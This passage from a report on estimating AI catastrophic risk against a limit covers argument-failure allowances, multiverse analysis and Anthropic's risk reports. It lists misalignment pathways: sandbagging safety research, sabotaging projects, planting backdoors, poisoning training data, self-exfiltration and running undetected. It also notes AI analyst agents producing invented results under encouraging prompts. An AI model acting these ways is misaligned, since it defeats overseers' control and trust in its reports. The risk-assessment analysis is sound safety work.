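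The coverage rules still leave gaps. The company-wide report can omit several internal models if each is about as risky as one in an earlier report, even though together they would add to the total risk. It can also omit a public model released after one coverage date and withdrawn before the next, although Anthropic would publish a system card for that model.

The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Anthropic's rating for catastrophic alignment risk, which is "low", and refers to the August report for the reason. A reader cannot tell from this how much of the risk comes from the new models.

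Anthropic's reports also discuss a hypothetical industry-wide risk. In the February report, Anthropic defines "absolute" risk as the risk the industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. In the running example, this is the 1.0% for five identical companies. The figure would help a reader judge whether the developer's practices would be safe if everyone adopted them. The actual industry total could be higher or lower, depending on what the other four companies did.

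### Sites with several reactors

Nuclear regulators face a similar choice when one site has several reactors. The US benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, applies to each reactor separately. A site with four reactors at the benchmark would comply, although the chance of core damage somewhere on the site would be up to about 1 in 2,500 a year. In Britain, according to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. Because one plant can have several reactors, a limit per plant is closer to the total risk its neighbours face.

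Reactors on the same site are also not independent. In 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan knocked out power across much of the site, and three reactors melted down. Assessing each reactor separately can miss events that disable several at once and the strain on a crew that has to deal with them all.

AI models can share safeguards in the same way. If a fault removes all protection from one of the four models in the running example for a year, that model's risk rises from 0.05% to 0.25%, and the company's total rises to 0.40%. If all four models rely on the faulty safeguard, the total rises to 1.0%. Each affected model's risk is 0.25% in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only one model's estimate cannot tell whether the fault affects one model or all four.

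## Allowing for pathways nobody modelled

An estimate for one AI model or a whole company covers only what the analyst put into it. The 0.2% in the running example is the risk from lone actors and organised groups who attack in ways the analyst thought of. It leaves out unmodelled pathways, which are routes to catastrophe that no scenario covers, and it assumes that the analyst made no serious mistake. When the modelled risk is very low, the chance that the risk model is wrong can matter more than any of the risks it includes.

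### The argument-failure formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and let *A* mean that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with a sound argument or with an unsound one, and these cases do not overlap, so their probabilities add up:

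P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Applying the product rule to each term gives

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

The total risk is therefore the modelled risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. The report gives only the modelled risk, P(X | A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

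Suppose that the model in the running example has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the company-wide risk would be 1% a year in that case:

**90% × 0.2% + 10% × 1% = 0.18% + 0.10% = 0.28%**

The lower the modelled risk, the larger the relative effect:

| Modelled risk | Total risk | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.28% | 1.4 times |
| 0.05% (with a 95% safeguard credit) | 0.145% | 2.9 times |
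| 0.001% | 0.101% | About 100 times |

The developer fails in every row. The possibility of a wrong model contributes 0.10% by itself, so even a modelled risk of zero would not bring the total below the limit. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study of physics experiments, similarly concludes that the ceiling on the Large Hadron Collider's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed.

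A mistake could just as well have made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but argue that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value would be higher. Their argument is weaker for an estimate of 0.2%. If the analyst's most likely mistake was to overstate the number of attempts, the risk given a wrong model might be only 0.05%, and the total would fall to 0.185%.

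### Where the two extra numbers come from

To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into its background theory, the model built on that theory and the calculations. An unmodelled pathway is a flaw in the model. Their example is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, with most of the energy coming from that reaction.

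Past error rates offer a starting point, but they vary enormously. Ord and colleagues cite these three, shown here with their effect on the running example if the risk given a flaw is 1%:

| Evidence | Rate | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals would retract if all received top-tier scrutiny | 0.1% to 1% | 0.201% to 0.208% |
| Flawed statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% | 0.29% |
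| Errors in spreadsheets in real-world use | About 88% | 0.90% |

None of these is a good match for a model of AI risk. Retraction rates understate how often papers are flawed, because journals leave many flawed papers unretracted, while many spreadsheet errors make little difference to the result.

The risk if a safety argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues say few people would dispute how little anyone knows about it. The RHIC, a particle collider in New York State, had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence, but nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. After correcting for this, the researchers put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so in this case the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

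An analyst could estimate AI risk by extrapolating from smaller events. Beard and colleagues describe studies that assume a fixed relationship between the size of an attack and its frequency, then use past deaths from biological attacks to estimate the chance of a much larger one. This method does not require a list of scenarios, but the records come almost entirely from a world without capable AI. The other obvious option is to ask experts, but they would have to imagine that a model had failed without knowing how.

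The two numbers also depend on each other, because both depend on what "wrong" means. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious omission, which would make the risk 1%, and a 40% chance of a harmless error, which would leave it at 0.2%. An analyst who counts both as errors has a 50% chance of a wrong model and an average risk of 0.36% in that case. The total is still 0.28%:

| Chance that the model is wrong | Risk in that case | Total risk |
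|---|---|---|
| 10% (serious omissions only) | 1% | 0.28% |
| 50% (any error) | 0.36% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.60% |
| 10% | 0.36% | 0.216% |

The last two rows combine a number based on one definition of "wrong" with a number based on the other. A reviewer can catch this by asking for one definition that applies to both numbers.

The 1% also covers all the developer's models together. Applying it to each of the four models separately would raise the developer's total from 0.28% to 0.58%.

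### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report had to deal with the same problem in words. Its argument about misalignment covers eight pathways to catastrophic harm:

| Where the harm occurs | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Holding back effort across the board; sabotaging particular projects |
| Future models | Hiding backdoors in code to help later misaligned models; poisoning their training data |
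| Control of the model | Copying itself out and operating independently; running undetected inside the company |
| Other organisations | Undermining research at other major AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments |

Anthropic then claims that this threat modelling is sufficient, so that low risk on the eight pathways supports a conclusion about misalignment as a whole. Its first reason is that it thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and these were the pathways it found. Its second is that, for each pathway, it believes it has a strong case that the harm is unlikely or that its staff would detect and stop it.

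The list has some merits, since several of its entries are broad and a reader can check the argument for each one. But a strong case about the eight known pathways is not evidence that no others exist. Only the first reason bears on whether the list is complete, and it is essentially that the company looked hard and found nothing else.

Mowshowitz calls the list useful and necessary but rejects the claim that it is sufficient. His main objection draws on machine learning, where developers test a model on a "held out test set" of examples they did not use in training. Anthropic knew its eight pathways when it designed its defences, so its success against them may not show how it would cope with a pathway it had not anticipated. The evidence would be stronger if someone else had chosen the eight and Anthropic's existing defences had turned out to cover them.

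He also worries about how Anthropic defines "severe" misalignment. Anthropic calls misalignment severe if it could contribute to one of the company's priority pathways, so an argument that severe misalignment is unlikely does not cover misalignment that could cause a catastrophe only in some other way.

Anthropic's February report used the same eight pathways and had a separate section on others. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the argument elsewhere in the report missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. The report also overlooked the contractor platforms where, as The Next Web described, the biological-weapons filters were off. These omissions make a 0.1% chance of a flaw hard to defend, although two omissions in one report do not establish an error rate.

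Anthropic allowed for being wrong when it raised its rating to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents "in an abundance of caution". Mowshowitz agreed that uncertainty about the model would justify at least "low" even if he accepted every claim. Without numbers, however, nobody can tell how large the allowance was or whether another incident should increase it.

### Adding nothing or a fixed allowance

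An analyst with a numeric estimate has several options. The table applies four of them to the original developer and to a version with a 95% safeguard credit:

| Treatment | Original developer | With a 95% credit |
|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| Fixed allowance (10% chance of a wrong model, 1% risk in that case) | 0.28% | 0.145% |
| Search that finds one new scenario with a risk of 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
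| Range that leaves the risk under a wrong model open | 0.18% to 10.18% | 0.045% to 10.045% |

The original developer fails under all four. With the higher credit, the choice of treatment decides the result.

Adding nothing for unmodelled pathways is defensible if the regulator has already made the limit stricter to allow for omissions. It also keeps guesses out of the estimate. But it rewards analysts for modelling few scenarios, because each one they omit counts as zero risk. Early nuclear risk studies, for example, left out some hazards. An analyst who wants a higher figure can abuse this treatment too, by quietly raising the probabilities of the modelled steps to make up for missing pathways, and the estimate would not show how much this added.

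A fixed allowance makes that margin explicit. If a regulator sets the same two numbers for everyone in advance, no developer can adjust them after seeing its result. But a developer that sets its own can easily choose numbers that let it pass. With the 95% credit, changing the allowance to a 5% chance of a wrong model and a 0.5% risk in that case halves the total, from 0.145% to 0.0725%, and there is little evidence for either pair of numbers.

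Someone who wants to block a technology can do the opposite and raise either number until the developer fails. At the extreme, this is what philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", in which even a very improbable disaster can justify prohibiting almost anything if it is imagined to be large enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the charge that the concern is trivial but does not help anyone choose between 0.5% and 1%.

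Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that nobody can completely rule out dropping a pencil causing a disaster. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. Adding an allowance for unmodelled pathways therefore requires some reason to think that the activity is more dangerous than not doing it.

Analysts can avoid choosing the numbers by working backwards from the limit, as Ord and colleagues did for the Large Hadron Collider. They supposed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion people and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed. The probability of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument that justified such a low figure. In the running example with a 95% credit, assuming a 1% risk if the model is wrong, the developer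 passes only if the chance of a wrong model is below about 5.3%. A reviewer may find it easier to judge whether the evidence supports that bound than to choose a probability from scratch.

A fixed allowance also doesn't reward a developer for checking its work, although an independent second argument should reduce the allowance. One safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to behave in the way a disaster required, and that any that did would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent models each had a 10% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 1% of the time, and the developer with the 95% credit would pass at 0.06%. But two models that start from the same list of scenarios will miss the same pathways, even if different teams do the calculations carefully.

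### Searching for new scenarios

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose making the list longer in a systematic way. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each round of their process is meant to move an event from the last group into the imagined one:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and where someone could have stopped it.
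2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The agency adds the result to the estimates for observed and imagined events, publishes it and starts again.

This is based on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst loses by not searching. If the analyst would have thought of an imagined event anyway with probability π, then

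**average underestimate = (1 − π) × frequency of the event × average loss**

Suppose a search in the running example finds a scenario with a marginal risk of 0.05% after safeguards, and the analyst would have had a 20% chance of including it without the search. Not searching would then understate the risk by 0.04 percentage points on average. The formula covers only scenarios that the search finds. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that searches will still miss some scenarios, and that people who search may become overconfident about what is left.

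Separating writers from underwriters is the main protection against exaggeration. Writers have to imagine the worst, but underwriters can then judge it extremely unlikely. If both groups are equally alarmed, a single frightening story could push the total over a limit. An agency that wanted a high figure could also commission several versions of the same attack and add them together.

A developer that wanted a low figure could commission dull or familiar stories and cite how many it had as proof of thoroughness. Very specific stories also lower the figure, since a radiological bomb on one street corner on one date is far less likely than a radiological attack of any kind. The reviewer should check whether the underwriters priced the story itself or the wider class of events it represents.

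A developer can test its list of pathways by having a second team write one without seeing the first. Suppose the developer has eight pathways, an outside team finds ten, and five appear on both lists. If every pathway were equally easy to find and the teams worked independently, the estimated total would be 8 × 10 / 5 = 16. The teams have found 13 between them, which leaves about three undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious pathways. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the pathways are, but the exercise would give Anthropic's claim of completeness something like the held-out test that Mowshowitz wanted.

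Publishing the stories could help attackers. It could also help a misaligned AI, which Carpenter and colleagues note might prefer actions that people had not imagined or prepared for. They suggest keeping some stories private, although outsiders could not then check how good the search was.

### Belief and plausibility

An analyst can report how much is unknown instead of guessing the risk from unknown pathways. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen one side with a star and two blank sides, and the other three are hidden. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the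 visible sides.

For AI risk, Lohn would have experts divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Belief is the first share, and Plausibility is the first plus ignorance. The usual single probability can hide large differences between them:

| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
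| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

The probability here is the first share divided by the sum of the first two, so it leaves out how much the expert does not know.

In the running example, a 10% chance of a wrong model becomes 10% ignorance. Belief is 90% × 0.2% = 0.18%, and Plausibility is 0.18% + 10% = 10.18%. The argument-failure formula gives the same two values if the risk under a wrong model is 0% or 100%, respectively. The fixed allowance gives 0.28%, which lies between them, because it assumes that this risk is 1%.

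This treatment is open to abuse because each side can report the figure that suits it. With the 95% credit, a developer could report the Belief of 0.045% and meet the 0.1% limit, while a critic could report the Plausibility of 10.045%, about 100 times the limit. To get Plausibility below the limit, a developer would have to show that its ignorance was below 0.1%, which is unrealistic for a new technology. A regulator using this method would need to decide in advance whether the limit applies to Belief or Plausibility.

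Analysts must also choose a rule for combining experts' judgements. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If both assign it to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both figures, while another, which treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming and adds that analysts have less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities.

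Even so, a developer can use the extra figures to work out what it needs to do. If Belief is above the limit, the known scenarios are already too dangerous, and the developer needs better safeguards or a less capable model. If only Plausibility is above the limit, searching for missing pathways and testing the assumptions behind the estimate may do more good.

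## Running every defensible version of the model

The allowance for missing pathways is the last of seven modelling choices in the running example. So far, this report has changed the choices one at a time. In practice an analyst makes all seven together, and another competent analyst might make every one differently. A complete set of choices is called a specification, and each specification yields one estimate. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst computes and reports the estimate from every defensible specification.

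### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

The researchers who named the method in 2016 used it to re-examine a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single. The original team had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, whether "dating" meant being in a relationship, and whom to exclude. Their first experiment allowed 120 reasonable combinations of such decisions, and only seven gave a statistically significant result, meaning one that would be unusual if there were no effect.

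Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a similar method in *Specification Curve*. They consider a specification reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not merely repeat another one. The analyst runs every reasonable specification and plots the results from lowest to highest, with marks under each point showing which options produced it. A reader can see the whole range of results and which options cluster at either end.

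Simonsohn and colleagues' main example was a 2014 paper claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Critics published four replies, each proposing a different analysis in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn's team identified five decisions behind the claim, such as whether to leave out the deadliest storms and how to measure the femininity of a name. Combining the options gave 1,728 specifications, whose estimates of the effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more deaths.

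They also re-examined an experiment in which researchers sent employers made-up CVs under names that were either distinctively Black or not:

| | Hurricane names | Job applications |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 1,728 | 90 |
| Results in the direction the original paper claimed | 1,704 | 90 |
| Results in that direction and statistically significant | 37 | 85 |

Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the hurricanes' names 500 times and reran all 1,728 specifications each time to see what chance alone would produce. In 425 of the shuffled datasets, at least 37 results were significant. The finding about job applications easily passed the same kind of test.

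The hurricane results also show why agreement between specifications can mislead. Almost 99% of the specifications gave results in the same direction, but the results from shuffled datasets were often nearly as one-sided. This happened because all the specifications used the same storms, so their results were not independent evidence.

Analysts often get different results from the same data. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, report on a project that gave the data from each of 100 published studies to at least five independent analysts. Of the 504 new analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Only about a third of the effect sizes were close to the original. Analysts who rated their own expertise highly were no more likely to match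 the published result.

### The procedure for a risk model

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give a general guide to multiverse analysis. An analyst could adapt it to a risk estimate as follows:

1. Define the result of interest, which here is the estimated risk and whether it falls below the limit.
2. List every modelling choice and the options for each.
3. Write down why each option is defensible, before computing any results.
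4. Remove combinations that do not make sense together.
5. Compute an estimate for every remaining specification.
6. Plot the estimates in order, with the options under each one.
7. Find which choices move estimates across the limit.

For the third step, Short and colleagues suggest considering whether an option would pass peer review if it were the only one the analyst had used. They also recommend registering the list in advance, so nobody can drop an inconvenient option later.

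The fourth step is necessary because two options can each be reasonable but incompatible. For example, if a risk model has a separate step for avoiding arrest and also uses success rates that already reflect arrests, it counts arrests twice.

The number of specifications is the product of the number of options for each choice, so it grows quickly. Seven choices with two options each give 128 specifications, and ten choices with three options each give 59,049. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest drawing a few thousand at random if there are too many to compute.

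Their shuffling test can't be applied to a catastrophe estimate, because there is no dataset of catastrophes to shuffle. A multiverse analysis of a risk model can show how much its estimates depend on modelling choices, but not whether any of them is right.

### The running example in 128 versions

Each of the seven choices in the running example has an original option and one alternative:

| Choice | Original option | Alternative | Estimate if only this choice changes |
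|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Lone actors and organised groups | Lone actors only | 0.12% |
| Baseline | No AI | Existing models | 0.08% |
| Steps | Five | A sixth step, 80% likely | 0.16% |
| Pooling rule for attempts | Mean (2.0) | Median (0.9) | 0.09% |
| Safeguard credit | 80% | 95% | 0.05% |
| Unit of account | The whole company | Each of four models | 0.05% |
| Allowance for a wrong model | None | 10% chance, with a risk of 1% in that case | 0.28% |

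The first six alternatives multiply the estimate by 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.25 respectively. Applying all six to the original 0.20% gives about 0.001%, the lowest of the 128 estimates. The highest, 0.28%, comes from the original specification with the allowance added. In the per-model versions, the risk under a wrong model is 0.25% instead of 1%, because the 1% covers all four models together.

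In total, 93 of the 128 specifications fall below the 0.1% limit:

| | Whole company | Each model |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 29 of 32 pass | 32 of 32 pass |
| With the allowance | 0 of 32 pass | 32 of 32 pass |

The three versions that exceed the limit without an allowance are the original estimate (0.20%), the version with a sixth step (0.16%) and the version with lone actors only (0.12%). Adding the sixth step and counting only lone actors lowers the estimate to 0.096%, which is under the limit, though neither change is enough alone. With the allowance, every company-wide version exceeds the limit because the allowance itself adds 0.10%.

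The median of these estimates is about 0.03%, roughly a sixth of the original. It is weak evidence about the developer, because the six alternatives that lower the estimate were chosen for the example because they lower it. Someone who wanted a higher figure could have chosen different alternatives.

For example, the section on conditional steps included a version in which attackers differ in ability. In that version, attackers had a 3.9% chance of success using the developer's models and 0.1% without AI, and the estimate was about 1.5%, more than five times the highest of the 128 estimates. Among the 32 specifications with a no-AI baseline and no allowance, 29 pass at a success rate of 0.6%, but only 10 would pass at 3.9%. Letting attackers differ in ability is at least as defensible as the other options, and leaving it out makes the developer look much safer.

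### An incoherent combination

The 128 specifications also contain a contradiction. Half use existing models as the baseline, while the other half credit the safeguards as if a blocked attacker had no other AI. An analyst can investigate whether usable rival models exist, and every specification should use the same answer.

Suppose that the rival models exist, give each attempt a 0.4% chance of success and are open to anyone the developer's safeguards block. The estimates with existing models as the baseline stay the same. But with a no-AI baseline and an 80% credit, the original estimate becomes

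**2 × (20% × 0.6% + 80% × 0.4%) − 0.2% = 0.68% per year**

When the same correction is applied to every version with a no-AI baseline, only 69 of the 128 specifications pass, and the highest estimate is 0.71%.

Multiplying the options together would not have revealed this error, because each option looks reasonable alone. Short and colleagues therefore recommend judging whole combinations. A practical way to do this is to write a sentence describing the world each specification assumes, then look for sentences that cannot all be true.

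### Monte Carlo simulation and sensitivity indices

A Monte Carlo simulation also produces thousands of results, but it usually varies the inputs within a single specification. Murray and colleagues represent each cyberattack scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities and the links between them. They draw values for those quantities from the experts' ranges, but the attack steps and the baseline are the same in every draw. Running a million draws instead of a thousand would make the average more precise but would not show how the result would change with a different baseline.

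If an analyst in the running example let the number of attempts vary from 0.1 to 8.3 a year, the simulated risk would range from 0.01% to 0.83%, with an average of about 0.20%. Every draw would still use a no-AI baseline, an 80% credit and a company-wide unit. The analyst can combine the two methods by running one simulation for each specification and comparing the 128 averages with the limit.

A sensitivity index measures how much of the spread in a model's results comes from one input. The simplest version is

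**index = variance of the average results for each option / variance of all the results**

For the unit of account, the average over the 64 company-wide estimates is 0.093%, and the average over the 64 per-model estimates is 0.023%. The variance of these two averages is 36% of the variance of all 128 estimates, so the index is 36%. The table gives the index for each choice in the original 128 specifications, before the correction for rival models:

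| Choice | Passing with the original option | Passing with the alternative | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of account | 29 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 36% |
| Allowance | 61 of 64 | 32 of 64 | 26% |
| Safeguard credit | 45 of 64 | 48 of 64 | 8% |
| Baseline | 45 of 64 | 48 of 64 | 4% |
| Pooling rule | 45 of 64 | 48 of 64 | 3% |
| Scenarios | 46 of 64 | 47 of 64 | 1% |
| Steps | 46 of 64 | 47 of 64 | 0.3% |

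The indices sum to 78%. The remaining 22% comes from interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. For example, the allowance can add as much as 0.1 percentage points to a company-wide estimate but at most 0.025 points to a per-model one.

An index describes the spread of the estimates but not their position relative to the limit. The index for the safeguard credit is about twice that for the baseline, but switching either one changes the number of passing specifications by the same amount. If the limit were 10%, every specification would pass and none of the choices would affect the decision, but the indices would not change. An analyst comparing an estimate with a limit therefore needs the pass counts as well.

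The index for steps is low partly because of the alternative used in the example. If the alternative had been the 3.9% success rate, this choice would have affected the results much more. An index measures only the effect of the options the analyst listed.

### Why 93 of 128 is not a probability

The share of specifications that pass, 73%, is not the chance that the developer is under the limit, because the specifications may not be equally likely to be correct and they share many of the same assumptions. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call confusing the two an "illusion of probability". *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) also does not assume that the frequencies of results in a multiverse are probabilities.

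The share of specifications that pass also depends on which options the analyst includes. If the analyst adds a third unit of account (one release over three months in service), all 64 new specifications pass. The total rises to 157 of 192, or 82%, even though the developer is no safer.

An alternative is to treat every result from a defensible specification as possible, without saying how likely it is. The developer's risk could then be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.28%, which includes values above and below the limit. Rohrer and colleagues point out that this makes sense only if every specification is justified, since a single bad one can stretch the range. They also say the approach is unattractive to researchers, who usually want a firmer conclusion.

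### Disputes over what to include

Rohrer and colleagues' more basic criticism is that researchers disagree about which specifications belong in a multiverse. The critics include people who have worked on these methods. Gelman helped write the 2016 paper that named the multiverse method, and Rohrer has used specification curves in her own research. One of their examples concerns teenagers' use of digital technology. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis on three datasets and concluded that the link with well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of their decisions, ran their own analysis of the same datasets, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

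In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman explains why this should be expected. Researchers who cannot agree on one analysis have no particular reason to agree on a list of hundreds. The number of analyses may also make readers too confident, because finding a flaw in one analysis takes some effort and finding the separate flaws in hundreds may be impossible.

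The critics' other main objection is that the specifications may answer different questions. Rohrer and colleagues cite a multiverse analysis in political science whose results varied widely. When the sociologist Katrin Auspurg reanalysed it with a single clear question, she found that many of the models were no longer justified and that those models had produced much of the variation.

This objection applies to the running example. The risk from one model and the risk from the whole company are different quantities, so a difference between them is not uncertainty about either, and an average of the two does not describe anything. The same is true of risk compared with no AI and risk compared with existing models. An analyst can sensibly average over the number of attempts per year and the effectiveness of the safeguards, because these are facts that nobody knows exactly.

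If the limit is defined as applying to the whole company and measured against a baseline of no AI, only 32 of the original 128 specifications fit it. Of these, 13 (41%) pass, compared with 73% of the full set. The result then depends on whether the limit includes the allowance, since 13 of the 16 specifications without it pass and none of the 16 with it do. Much of the apparent uncertainty in the example therefore comes from an imprecise limit, and a regulator could remove that uncertainty without new evidence by defining the limit more precisely.

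### Replies to the critics

Short and colleagues say a specification should meet two separate tests. It is defensible if an analyst could justify using it alone, and equivalent to another if the two are interchangeable ways of answering the same question. Per-model and company-wide estimates can both be defensible without being equivalent, so they belong in separate multiverses.

The distinction helps, but applying it requires judgement. Rohrer and colleagues expect researchers to be unsure in many cases whether two analyses are equivalent. The safeguard credit in a risk model is one such case. An 80% credit based on novices and a 95% credit based on the developer's own testers might be two estimates of the same quantity, or they might describe protection against different attackers.

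*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) offers a different remedy, in which many researchers rather than one team propose the options. For a risk estimate, a regulator could invite the developer, its critics and independent experts to submit options before anyone computes a result. A critic would probably have submitted the 3.9% success rate. Crowdsourcing makes it harder for one side to choose only options that favour it, but it does not settle which submissions are reasonable.

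Simonsohn and colleagues anticipated that experts would draw up different lists of specifications, and argued that comparing the lists still shows what the experts disagree about. If two experts get different answers because one considers the other's specifications invalid, they need to discuss theory. The disagreement is superficial if they accept the same specifications but each reported a different one. In the hurricane dispute, even with the original paper's set of storms and its treatment of property damage, changing almost any arbitrary decision made the effect insignificant, so readers did not need to decide whether the critics' methods were better.

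A developer and a regulator could compare their lists in the same way. If the developer's estimate passes only with a median and the regulator's fails only with a mean, they can concentrate on the pooling rule.

Rohrer and colleagues consider the method valuable for criticising a published result and showing that a different analysis was possible, but they warn against using it to avoid decisions that require theory. The running example supports this view, since the 128 specifications are good evidence that a single estimate of 0.05% would be fragile but poor evidence of the actual risk.

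### Multiverse analysis and estimates of AI catastrophe

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a multiverse analysis of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Several researchers have come close by varying either a model's inputs or one part of its structure.

Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents an online tree of pathways by which AI could cause a disaster. Readers set their own probability for each pathway, test how much their total depends on their assumptions and compare their answers with other people's. This makes disagreements easy to find. But readers change only the probabilities, while a multiverse analysis would also vary the structure of the tree.

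The health economist who surveyed readers of AI-risk forums changed the model's structure in two separate comparisons. One kept each respondent's answers together, and the other allowed for the order of events. The economist concluded that researchers had put too much effort into refining the inputs and too little into the structure. But nobody knows what the estimate would be under every combination of the options.

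The main obstacle is probably getting the inputs. Every option in the running example comes with a number, so a computer can recalculate it 128 times in an instant. In a real risk model, some options need new estimates from experts. For instance, to use existing models as the baseline, SaferAI would need another round of elicitation to estimate how well attackers do with those models.

### Analyses by AI agents

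AI agents can write and run code with little supervision, so producing alternative analyses now takes much less work. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents based on four language models test three hypotheses, each on a different dataset. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. For each hypothesis, the agents had to estimate the same specified quantity but could choose their own methods.

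Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed a check by a separate AI auditor, which looked for invented results and invalid methods. The analyses that passed still reached conflicting conclusions. On the dataset about television news and political views, they even disagreed about the direction of the effect.

The researchers also varied the instructions, telling some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and explicitly encouraging others to search for analyses that supported it. The share of agents that found support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible had only a modest effect. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 21% of those with sceptical instructions. These rejections reduced the gap but did not close it.

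A developer's staff could similarly ask an agent to find a defensible specification that puts the risk estimate below a limit, and the agent might find one with no errors. Bertran and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data, and reporting a multiverse with any AI-generated analysis.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, used the same ability to build a checking procedure. They first gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. The agents disagreed, often because of a single choice. For example, whether they measured trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation in their estimates of how volume had changed. Reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it greatly, but largely because they copied the reports.

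Gao and Xiao's procedure gives each task to a different agent. One lists the possible choices in a published paper, another rejects invalid options before any results exist, a third computes the remaining specifications, and a fourth checks the work. They applied it to ten published papers and obtained 1,755 estimates for tens of dollars per paper. The papers mostly did not discuss the choices that could overturn their conclusions. In five of the ten, the authors claimed that a result was robust, but their own data did not support the claim.

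This division of labour would suit risk estimation, since it prevents anyone from rejecting an option because of its result. But agents may consider too few options. In the stock-market experiment, they explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had, so a risk analyst who relied on them might report too narrow a range of estimates.

Estimates by AI models have the same weakness. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers who answered the same question in an earlier survey. Models released since March 2026 agreed even more closely than older ones.

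Kauk thinks language models probably repeat an average of what people have written, so their agreement does not show that the risk is well understood. An analyst who used ten language models in place of experts in a multiverse analysis might get ten similar estimates and conclude that the choice of expert hardly matters, when human experts would have given very different estimates.

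## What happened when other industries estimated risk against a limit

Other industries have evidence of how far analysts differ in practice, whereas the 128 versions of the running example show only how far they could differ. Chemical engineers have compared several teams' estimates for the same plant. Nuclear engineers produced a famous estimate that experts criticised in detail and that could later be compared with an actual accident. Banks save money when their own risk estimates are low, and economists have studied how this affects the estimates.

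### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

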